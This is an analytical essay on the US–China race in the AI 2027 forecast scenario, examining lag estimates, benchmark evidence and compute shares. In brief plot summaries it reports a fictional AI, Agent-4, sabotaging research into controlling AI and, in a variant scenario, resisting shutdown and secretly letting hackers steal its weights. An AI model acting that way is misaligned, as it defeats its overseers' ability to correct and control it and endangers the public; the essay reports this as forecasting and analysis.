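# US–China lead dynamics in the AI 2027 scenario

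## What AI 2027 is and who races in it

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* forecasts the next few years of artificial intelligence as a month-by-month story beginning in mid-2025. In the story, an American company uses its own AI systems to speed up AI research, and by the end of 2027 those systems are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. A Chinese rival follows a few months behind. Both companies are fictional, but *AI 2027* gives numbers for most parts of the race, including how far the follower trails, how much computing power each side has, and how much faster research goes when AI does part of it. Readers can use those numbers to examine whether a lead of a few months would matter as much in reality as it does in the story.

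The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, published the scenario on 3 April 2025 with five authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI until 2024. In 2021 he wrote a similar but shorter forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and the authors offer its record as a reason to take the new one seriously. For example, Scott Alexander noted in his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo had foreseen sweeping American controls on AI chip exports, though he expected them in mid-2024 and they came in late 2022. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the others' drafts in a livelier style. The other three authors, according to the project's *About Us* page, are Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the top of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, who founded an AI safety advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science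 student specialising in AI chip production and use.

### How the authors wrote it

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland recalled writing the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined around mid-2024. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued this way until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and repeated the process. They report that they were not steering towards any particular outcome. They first wrote the ending in which the race continues, then a more hopeful branch from the same starting point.

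AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance or technical AI work. The AI Futures Project also gives higher counts of over 30 exercises and hundreds of reviewers. A tabletop exercise is a role-playing game in which people act out how a crisis might unfold, in this case with 8 to 14 players over four hours. The project's version opens in the scenario's April 2027, when a US company has just automated its coding and China has already stolen the AI that does it. The authors start there because it is the last moment in the scenario that feels to them anything like a robust prediction. The games then diverge considerably. Most end with superintelligence, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a world war. The games are probably some guide to how informed people expect governments to behave,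 but they aren't independent evidence that China would succeed in stealing the AI, since every game begins after the theft.

Five research supplements, described on the AI Futures Project's *Research* page, accompany the story. Dean's compute forecast covers how many AI chips the world will make and how many AI workers they could run. The timelines forecast, by Nikola Jurkovic and Lifland, estimates when AI will first match the best human coders. The takeoff forecast, by Kokotajlo and Lifland, estimates the time from then to superintelligence, which they think could plausibly be about a year. Dean also wrote the security forecast, on the theft of models and research secrets, and Kokotajlo wrote the forecast of what goals the AIs would end up with.

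Lifland told AXRP that the story is only partly the output of these models. The compute work came early and went more or less straight into the scenario. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when shifting the plot by a year, or making the takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have required a lot of rewriting. They influenced the spacing of the milestones, but otherwise they mainly explain the authors' reasoning. The pace of the race therefore rests more on judgement than its chip numbers, which come from a model that preceded the final text.

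### What kind of prediction it is

The year in the title was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. The median falls after the mode when a forecaster thinks something could come soon but could also take decades. While the team was writing, Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", the stage at which AI rapidly improves AI, moved from 2027 to 2028. The other authors' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

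A July 2025 revision to the timelines model moved its median back by a year and a half, and several newspapers then reported that the forecasters had postponed their forecast. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) objected that the press had compared the old mode with new medians, but conceded that the old medians had not been displayed very prominently. By August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had moved the forecasters' expected dates slightly earlier again.

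Their confidence also varies within the story. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extrapolated existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI itself changes those trends, and they think the rise in AI capabilities that takes a year in the scenario could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. This uncertainty especially affects the US–China race, because the theft and almost everything that follows from it happen in 2027. Lifland said in the AXRP interview that the team tried to get the large features right, then filled in specifics they knew were individually unlikely.

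AI 2027 presents its scenario as a prediction, not advice. It treats slowing down at the story's decisive moment as the better choice, but does not endorse either ending as a plan.

### The companies and what they compete with

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the leading American AI company is OpenBrain, which is fictional to avoid singling out a real company. *AI 2027* places the other companies three to nine months behind it. China's leading company, DeepCent, is fictional for the same reason, and a footnote lists DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba among the strong Chinese projects. DeepCent begins as one firm among several. From mid-2026 the Chinese government gradually merges the country's best AI researchers into a collective led by DeepCent, so by the summer of 2027 OpenBrain faces something close to a national programme.

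The trailing American companies have a smaller part. In July 2027 they release AIs nearly as capable as those OpenBrain had in January, and they lobby too late for rules that would slow OpenBrain down. They matter to the race mainly because of their datacentres. The White House draws up a plan to hand these to OpenBrain if China threatens the American lead.

Much of the contest is over compute, the computing power that companies use to train AI models, run them, and test new ideas in experiments. The usual measure of a training run is the number of additions and multiplications it takes. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. In the scenario, OpenBrain trains its late-2025 public model, Agent-0, with 10²⁷ and is building datacentres that could train a model with 10²⁸, 500 times as many as GPT-4 took (AI 2027 rounds this up to a thousand).

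Training produces a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves. In the scenario, each model's weights are a single file of several terabytes. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without having paid to develop it.

Better AI comes from more compute and from algorithmic progress, which means better methods for turning a given amount of compute into capability. Algorithmic progress includes finding a way to train a model as good as GPT-4 with half the compute, as well as inventing a new kind of system that can do things no earlier system could do with any amount of compute. AI 2027 attributes about half of recent AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute. In the scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's research 50% faster, which AI 2027 calls an "AI R&D progress multiplier" of 1.5. The multiplier covers only algorithmic progress, so OpenBrain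 makes as much of it in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without AI.

China has to buy, smuggle or manufacture its chips, but it can copy model weights if its agents get into the right servers. Many algorithmic secrets are simple enough for an employee to pass on in conversation.

### The story up to October 2027

In late 2025 OpenBrain trains Agent-1, a model especially good at helping with AI research. By mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind and short of chips. China's leader begins to nationalise AI research and sends most new chips to the Centralized Development Zone, a secured site at the Tianwan nuclear plant. His intelligence services prepare to steal OpenBrain's weights, and they expect only one chance.

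In February 2027, China steals Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. The US President responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage, and both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. In March, OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3, takes over its coding. By June, most of the company's human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful.

In August the White House commits to winning an arms race. It tightens chip controls and has the Pentagon plan strikes on Chinese datacentres. DeepCent is now two months behind. Chinese diplomats sound out the Americans about arms control but make no progress.

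Agent-4 arrives in September and is better at AI research than any human. It is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those OpenBrain tried to give it. Monitoring tools and the older Agent-3 find signs that it is sabotaging research into controlling AI. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4. The leadership hesitates because the evidence is circumstantial and a pause could let China take the lead.

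In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company managers to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. The scenario branches on the committee's 6–4 vote, which is to continue in one ending and to slow down in the other.

### Four milestones and a shrinking lag

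The authors mark the AIs' progress by four levels of ability. The dates are those of the ending in which the race continues.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | The job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The same for all the cognitive work of AI research | August 2027 |
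| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human at it | December 2027 |

Agent-3 is the superhuman coder. It can write and run any experiment, but it is weaker at what AI 2027 calls research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running, so humans still direct the work for a while. Agent-4 overcomes this weakness. AI 2027 dates this second milestone to August, although Agent-4 enters the narrative only in the September chapter. The intervals between milestones are five months, then three, then one.

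DeepCent's position relative to OpenBrain depends on the measure used. Its lag is how long ago OpenBrain was where DeepCent is now. This falls from six months in mid-2026 to two in August 2027, so by this measure China has made up most of the distance. The capability gap is the difference between what the two sides' AIs can do on the same day. In early 2026, Agent-1 multiplies the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 1.5, and AI 2027 describes it as being like a scatterbrained employee who needs careful management. Trailing such a system by some months is a modest handicap. By August 2027, OpenBrain's AIs multiply the speed of its algorithmic progress by 25 and DeepCent's by 10, and AI 2027 projects that the difference will grow.

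Both governments in the story react to the second measure. American officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent defenceless against cyberattack, and China's leaders conclude that small differences in AI now will mean critical military gaps soon. The AI Futures Project's *Summary* makes a similar claim about the public, which sees new models months after the companies have them. It says that once AI automates AI research, a delay of a few months becomes a huge difference in capability. If this is right, DeepCent can cut its lag by two-thirds and still end up further behind in capability.

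## The starting lag: six months behind one leading company

AI 2027 assumes that OpenBrain's competitors trail it by three to nine months in late 2025, and that DeepCent trails it by about six months in mid-2026. The AI Futures Project attributes DeepCent's lag to a lack of both chips and government support. The lag puts DeepCent roughly where OpenBrain was when it finished training Agent-1.

DeepCent's six-month lag is in the middle of the range for OpenBrain's competitors, so DeepCent is about as close to OpenBrain as a typical American rival is. Much of the American lead over China is therefore OpenBrain's alone. If OpenBrain stopped work, the nearest American competitor, three months behind it, would be only three months ahead of DeepCent.

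### The evidence from R1 and o1

*AI 2027* supports the six-month lag with one real comparison. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had released o1, a similar model, in December 2024. The two scored almost the same in DeepSeek's own tests. According to the State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition against 79.2% for o1, and 49.2% against 48.9% on a test of fixing real software. On some other tests o1 was ahead.

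By release date, DeepSeek trailed by about a month. In a footnote to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the true gap was wider. OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months, so it presumably had an earlier version about as good as R1 a few months before o1's launch.

The argument generalises. Suppose the leader reaches some level of ability and waits *a* months before releasing a model that good, while the follower waits *b* months. Then:

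true lag = lag between releases + *a* − *b*

Kokotajlo and Lifland mention only OpenAI's delay before release, although DeepSeek must have had one too. If OpenAI had an R1-level model for four months before releasing o1, and DeepSeek had R1 for one month before releasing it, the true lag was four months. These delays are only illustrative, since neither company's is known. Kokotajlo and Lifland's reasoning makes a one-month lag implausible, but it fits a lag of four months as well as one of six.

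The leader's delay in releasing its models also grows in the scenario. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a few months to pass between a company's internal results and a release, partly because of safety testing. OpenBrain later cites the danger of its models as a reason to tell the public less about them. Anyone in the story comparing only released models would therefore increasingly underestimate OpenBrain's lead.

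### What measurements in 2026 found

By 2026 there were several estimates of the real lag, all based on models that outsiders could test. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

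Epoch compared open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. In spring 2026 the two comparisons probably gave similar results, because strong Chinese models were often open. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April, scored 151.6, and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, five months before Kimi K2.6.

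The gap looks larger when measured in points than in months. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, about eight points higher. The average gap since January was also about eight points. Epoch compares that to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

A lag of four or five months can coincide with a score gap equal to eight months of progress because scores jump when new models are released. Kimi K2.6 scored slightly above GPT-5, released in August 2025, and slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, released that November. Its lag is five months measured from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight measured from GPT-5. Epoch's uncertainty range for each of these models is also about eleven points wide, so the average over many models is more reliable than a comparison of any two.

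A calculation from June 2026 has the same feature. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and measured each open model's lag behind the first closed model that scored at least as high. By this measure, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4 months are the time Z.ai took to reach a level that others had already passed, not the time it will need to gain the next nine points.

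The US government estimated a longer lag. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an agency that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. It compared the best publicly released American and Chinese models on its own selection of tests and put DeepSeek's model about eight months behind. CAISI had judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, though still behind the leading American ones. In July 2026, CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but again found it behind the leading American models.

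The choice of tests could explain much of the difference between four months and eight. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions are not available to developers. It found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, plausibly because developers tune their models to well-known tests or because the questions end up in the training data. Doubling Epoch's four months gives CAISI's eight, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The private results are also biased. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a poor installation can make a model look worse than it is.

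Estimates for particular skills are mostly towards the longer end. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which collects the institute's findings, gives an October 2026 figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index. In September, Epoch found open models about seven months behind at reasoning from photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. That test used only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture. The best scores on it had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag there can mean a wide capability gap.

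Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 seems to contradict all of this. According to the State of AI Report, it concludes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has effectively closed. The same article notes that Chinese models have entered the top five on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, though none has taken and held first place. But if the best models all get similar scores, a follower can be within a few points of the leader and still need several months to produce an equally good model.

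The numerical estimates for 2026 range from about three and a half to eight months. Six months was a good forecast for released models, especially for one made more than a year in advance. It is harder to say whether it also holds for unreleased models, which are the ones that matter in the story. American companies may keep their best models private for longer than Chinese companies do, in which case the true lag is longer than these estimates. Chinese companies could also have better models than the ones they release. A general index also does not isolate the ability to speed up AI research, which drives the events of AI 2027. A Chinese company that had copied the outputs of American models might do well on the tests without being equally good at producing the next advance.

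### Whether one company leads

Within days of the scenario's publication, Max Harms disputed the other assumption, that one company is the front-runner and everyone else is at least three months behind. He thought this was seriously wrong. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (April 2025), he argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were close together and that the competition between them was a large part of the story. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, published the essay as his personal views.

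Harms also expected the companies to stay close because of what he called slipstream effects. Researchers take their knowledge to other companies, talk at parties and publish results, and some companies' secrets get stolen. OpenAI had already lost a clear lead, and Harms thought later leaders would too. He acknowledged the counterargument in AI 2027 that the company with the best AI can use it to speed up its research and pull further ahead. Even so, he predicted that in January 2027 OpenBrain's competitors would be training agents less than two months behind its own.

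Harms had less objection to treating the Chinese companies as one, since he thought their government was likely to centralise them. But he doubted that they were falling further behind. He expected China to be content to follow closely for some time. He also wouldn't have been surprised if it had drawn level or even taken the lead by August 2027, because he thought a centralised China could develop better algorithms than a divided West, despite having fewer chips. Some of his slipstream effects would also help China, since it too can read published papers and use spies.

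A member of the AI 2027 team replied to Harms in the discussion of *Thoughts on AI 2027* on the forum LessWrong. He pointed out that the team's own tabletop exercises did not merge the American companies into one. Over the previous six months, he had also come to believe that the race was closer than he had thought, which counted against this part of the scenario. But he still considered a single leader a reasonable guess. If the companies were level only because OpenAI had stumbled, he argued, regression to the mean could put one of them a couple of months ahead again within a few years.

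Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusual result to be followed by a more ordinary one, so the argument works only if a clear lead is normal for the industry. Lifland has since given a reason to doubt this. He told AXRP that OpenAI had been ahead mostly because it started using much more compute before the others did. If so, its lead was unusual, and there was no particular reason for a gap of several months to return once competitors had comparable compute.

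Epoch's scores for late 2025 also support Harms's view. AI 2027 has every competitor at least three months behind the leader at that point. In reality, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November with a score of 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed just over three weeks later with 153.7. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.3, and OpenAI released a model that scored 155.9. Google regained the top score two weeks later with 156.6. The scores are too uncertain to show who was ahead on any of these dates, and unreleased models could have been further apart. But these results show little sign of one company holding a steady lead of three to nine months.

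AI 2027 has a single leading company partly for practical reasons. Lifland recalled that OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the team began writing, so they assumed by default that it would stay ahead. As publication approached, they could see the gap between the companies narrowing, but, as with the timeline, a change would have required too much rewriting. He now thinks a close race is more likely, and that the team might have predicted this if they had guessed that compute would not be concentrated in one company.

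### A version with two close rivals

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario in which three American companies are ahead of China instead of one. Steven Veld wrote it during a research training programme, with Kokotajlo and Lifland closely involved in choosing the events. OpenBrain enters 2027 with two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind, while China's DeepCent is more than six months behind.

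OpenBrain still pulls away over the summer, largely because the other two companies are more careful. Elaris has its AI reason in text that people can read, which is slower than the method OpenBrain adopts. NeuroMorph releases a model that removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. The company then raises the share of its compute devoted to safety from 4% to 9%, while OpenBrain devotes 3%. By August both competitors are losing ground, even though the race started close and the scenario was written to explore a close race.

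The second-placed companies matter most in October, when the evidence against Agent-4 becomes public. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. The United States can give up its best AI because Elaris has another capable model, Elara-3. In early November the United States still falls behind China for the first time, because Agent-4 had secretly let Chinese hackers steal its weights and DeepCent used what it learned from them to improve its own AI. By December the United States has narrowly regained the lead, after the government moves most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris.

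Veld thinks a close race makes each company less willing to slow down. It also makes them release powerful models sooner, because they need revenue and investment, which gives the public and the government more warning. In his story, the warning matters more than the reluctance to slow down. The hospital deaths have already alarmed people by the time the Agent-4 memo leaks, and the government responds more forcefully than in AI 2027. Veld gave little weight to the added pressure to cut corners, since OpenBrain already spends little on safety in the original. More companies also mean more kinds of AI, which raises the chance that at least one has the goals its developers intended.

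The happier result can't be credited to the one-month lags alone, because Veld also had Agent-4 resist shutdown, assumed that controlling AI is slightly easier, and made the American government somewhat more competent. Kokotajlo commented that the sequence of crises and a grand treaty felt a bit too fast and too optimistic, though similar things happen quite often in the project's tabletop exercises. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a world war might have broken out.

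Lifland described similar effects of a close race on AXRP. He expected a smaller gap between companies' internal models and the ones they release, which would make comparisons of released models a better guide to the true lag. He thought power might be less concentrated, but said the government could undo this by choosing a favourite. If it used one company's AI for everything and did what that company's chief executive wanted, that company could probably crush competitors whose models were nearly as good.

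A close race also changes how much of its lead over China the United States would lose by slowing down. If two competitors were a month behind the leader, stopping only the leader would shorten the US lead by about a month, at least at first. Stopping all three would shorten it by at least as much as stopping OpenBrain does in AI 2027, and would require the cooperation of companies that, as Lifland pointed out, don't really trust each other.

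## Compute shares and China's centralised programme

In AI 2027, the Chinese government begins merging the country's AI companies in mid-2026 to give DeepCent the support it has lacked, but it has no quick way to get more chips. How much the merger helps depends on how many chips China can pool and how many OpenBrain has.

Most of the numbers behind this part of the scenario come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which measures compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the processing power of one H100, the standard AI chip of 2024 from the American company Nvidia.

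| | Mid-2026 | February 2027 | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's share of world AI compute | 12% | not given | 10% |
| China's total | 3 million H100e | about 5 million | about 8.3 million |
| Chips in the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) | site just founded | 2 million H100e, 40% of China's total | 5 million H100e, 60% of China's total |
| DeepCent's compute | almost 50% of China's total | half of OpenBrain's | 75% of China's total |
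| OpenBrain's share of world AI compute | not given | not given | 20% |
| OpenBrain's average compute, from Dean | 4 million H100e | 7 million | 12 million |
| All US companies' share | not given | not given | 70% |

China's totals for 2027 follow from the CDZ figures, since 2 million is 40% of 5 million and 5 million is 60% of 8.3 million.

China's 3 million H100e in mid-2026 are double what it had a year before. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect about 800,000 of the new 1.5 million to come from 2 million of Huawei's 910C AI chips. Another 450,000 come from 60,000 smuggled Nvidia GB300s, each counted as almost nineteen 910Cs. The last 250,000 come from about a million weaker chips that China can import legally.

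These totals fit the supplement well. Dean expected the world's stock to grow from 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 40 million a year later and 100 million by the end of 2027, so each of the Chinese totals is roughly 11% of the world's. But he expected China to be using 13% of the world's compute at the end of 2027, a slightly larger share than the story gives it in August, and to devote nine-tenths of that to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. China's programme would then have 12% of the world's compute, compared with the leading company's 20%.

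The scenario's main text attributes all of China's 10% to DeepCent, while a footnote attributes only three-quarters of it. Depending on the figures used, DeepCent has between three-eighths and three-fifths of OpenBrain's compute, so the story's "half" is a fair middle value. Another footnote gives OpenBrain 100 million H100e in September 2027, which is almost certainly an error, because that is Dean's figure for the whole world three months later.

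### What pooling achieves

In August 2027, American companies together have seven times as much compute as China. But they compete with each other, and OpenBrain has only two-sevenths of the American total. If China gives all its compute to one project, the comparison becomes:

DeepCent ÷ OpenBrain = (10% × 1) ÷ (70% × 2/7) = 1/2

Without a merger, China's best project would have much less compute. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a follow-up to the scenario, put DeepSeek's share of the world's compute at barely 1%. Dean projects an average share of about 2% for the four biggest Chinese owners of AI chips (ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu). A company of either size would have between a twentieth and a tenth of OpenBrain's compute. The merger therefore gives China's best project five to ten times as much compute as it would otherwise have, which matters much more than whether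 China's national share is 10% or 15%.

The companies merge in stages. At first they share only ideas, because each is busy finishing its own work. By the end of 2026 they share model weights and divide jobs between their datacentres, so that one campus might train a new model while another generates training data and a third runs experiments. Sharing methods and data should also save compute, since the companies don't have to repeat each other's failed experiments.

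The CDZ adds physical security. By February 2027 China has cut the site's external connections and divided it internally, which is why the American cyberattacks that month do little damage. Not all of China's chips can go there, because many run recommendation algorithms for shops and social networks or sit in small, scattered clusters, and some companies ordered chips for other purposes before the merger. The CDZ receives over 80% of new chips in mid-2026 and close to 100% a year later.

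### What pooling cannot do

Pooling its chips gives China a large one-time gain. After that, DeepCent's compute can grow only as fast as China obtains new chips, and China's share of the world's compute falls from 12% to 10% while the merger is under way. The United States could also pool its chips, and it has seven times as many. The merger also does not make up for China's weaker models. In the story, China keeps falling behind on algorithms after the merger begins because OpenBrain's AIs are better at helping with research. This persuades Chinese intelligence to try to steal OpenBrain's model weights.

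China's chips are also older and more varied than OpenBrain's. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe several problems this causes. China needs more chips for the same processing power, which puts more strain on the network connecting them. Different types of chip are hard to connect efficiently. Huawei's chips can't use CUDA, Nvidia's widely used programming software, so the training code becomes more complicated, slower and more likely to fail. As a result, China's chips are idle more of the time than OpenBrain's.

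AI 2027 treats raising chip utilisation as mostly a matter of effort and testing, which suits Agent-2, a stolen AI that is good at coding. Within about a month, Agent-2 raises the average utilisation of China's chips almost to the American level. DeepCent still has half as much compute as OpenBrain, but it wastes less of it than before.

That is plausible for the software problems. Agent-2 can't do as much about the hardware. Huawei connects 384 of its chips in its CloudMatrix system, and according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the network has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's equivalent. Epoch AI also estimates that half of the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 will use slower memory, because fast memory is scarce. Agent-2 could give these chips the work least affected, but a count in H100e would still overstate what they can do. But CloudMatrix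 links over five times as many chips as one of Nvidia's standard racks, and Epoch considers this arguably Huawei's most competitive area.

### Why chips matter more once AI does the research

AI researchers think of ideas, write code to test them, and run the tests on chips. When people do the thinking and coding, their time is scarce. Dean estimated that OpenAI used about 4% of its compute for experiments in 2024, or an average of 10,000 H100s.

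Automation lets a company do far more thinking and coding, but each experiment still needs as many chips as before. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and 10,000 chips for experiments, or 100 chips per researcher. If AI multiplies the workforce by a thousand while the company buys twenty times as many chips, each researcher has only two chips. The AIs can choose their experiments more carefully, but most of their ideas will have to wait for chips.

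Dean expected the leading company to use 35% of its compute for experiments by late 2027 and only 6% to run the AIs doing the research. Running more AIs would leave fewer chips for testing their ideas. In the scenario's September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, which equals the thinking time of 15 million people. Its algorithmic progress is only about 50 times faster than it would be without AI, which AI 2027 attributes to a shortage of compute for experiments.

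Even if DeepCent steals a model and can run plenty of copies, it can test only about half as many ideas as OpenBrain. In August 2027 it progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. The scenario treats research speed as roughly proportional to compute, which is harsh on the smaller project, because DeepCent might lose less than half its speed if it ran its most promising experiments first and skipped the rest.

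### Shares of compute in 2025 and 2026

Dean's forecast of 18 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025 was about right. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported more than 15 million, and Epoch AI later gave a figure of 20 million.

Dean also forecast the leading company's compute well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e in 2025, four times as many as in 2024. That is 9–11% of the world's total, and Dean had expected about 9%. The world's total only tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share grew. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI forecasts that its datacentres will draw a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from about 1.9 in 2025. Dean's forecast for the leading company was 10 gigawatts by December 2027. If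 OpenAI meets its own forecast, it could well reach a 15–20% share, though it would have to outgrow the rest of the industry for two more years.

Estimates of China's share range from about 10% to 15%:

- Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 10% of AI compute has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States.
- Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a similar scenario about Europe, considers 11% plausible for 2026 and cites an Epoch estimate of 11.5% measured by electrical power. Measuring by power flatters China, because its chips use more electricity for the same amount of computing.
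- ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts it at about an eighth of the world's compute, including chips abroad that Chinese companies use through the cloud.
- Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites an earlier Epoch estimate of roughly 15%, against 70% for the United States.

The scenario's 12% is well inside this range. Its chip count also looks about right. In April 2026, Epoch estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. That implies a total of around 2 million. In the scenario, China's total grows from 1.5 million in mid-2025 to 3 million in mid-2026, which would put it at about the same level at the end of 2025.

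All these figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese AI systems as a lower bound because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. Epoch's smuggling estimate also excludes chips rented abroad through the cloud, which it notes American rules generally allow Chinese customers to use. These chips can help a Chinese company with its research, but Beijing could not move them to a sealed site at Tianwan, and the United States could try to cut off access to them.

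At the end of 2025, China as a whole probably had slightly more AI compute than OpenAI. A merger then could have produced a project about as large as the leading American one if China had given up all other uses of its chips. With half of the chips, as in the story's mid-2026, the project would have had about 60% of OpenAI's compute. It might also have put a larger share of its compute into research than OpenAI, which used about half of its own in 2025 to serve roughly a billion users. A state programme could choose to serve far fewer.

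### Where China would get more chips

In the scenario, China adds more than 5 million H100e between mid-2026 and August 2027. Huawei could supply only a small part of this. Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, worth 880,000 H100e, or less than 4% of the 23 million that Nvidia will ship. In *AI American Dream*, Feith cites an even lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which expects Huawei to produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

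Huawei made fewer chips than the scenario assumed for the year to mid-2026. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 chips, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Averaging that with Epoch's figure of 1.5 million for 2026 suggests a little over 1.1 million for the year to mid-2026, compared with the scenario's 2 million. The shortfall in compute is smaller, because the scenario counts each 910C as 0.4 H100e, while Epoch's figures for Huawei's 2026 chips average almost 0.6.

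Huawei's main problem is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that leading AI chips depend on. It has relied on memory and processor parts that it stockpiled or smuggled from abroad, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei had to use only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Dean expected rising Chinese production to help keep the country's share of compute roughly constant. That now looks too optimistic for 2027, unless China finds another source of memory.

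*Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a 2025 forum post, argued that Dean had underestimated Chinese manufacturing. It objected that his section on chip production practically ignores China, and pointed to Huawei's new CloudMatrix system. The section does focus mainly on the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix. But Dean included Chinese chips when he estimated each country's share, and the 2026 figures suggest that he gave them enough weight. CloudMatrix shows that Huawei can combine many weak chips into a strong system, but it doesn't increase the number of chips Huawei can make.

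The CDZ would also be far larger than Huawei's AI datacentre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site holds 81,000 H100e and draws 170 megawatts. In the scenario, the CDZ has 2 million H100e by February 2027, about 25 times as many. If it used chips similar to Horinger's, it would draw over 4 gigawatts, twice the scenario's figure. Smuggled Nvidia chips would reduce the power needed.

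The CDZ would also be ahead of the biggest American sites. Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI datacentre, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, the largest site would have about 1.6 million H100e in February 2027 and 2.8 million in August. The scenario's 5 million for the CDZ is almost double the August figure.

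Imports could change these prospects more quickly than Chinese factories could. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, it partly reversed this policy in 2026, allowing some leading chips into China if the US Treasury received 25% of the revenue. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) still described the American government as restricting China's supply, though Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and has an interest in the restrictions.

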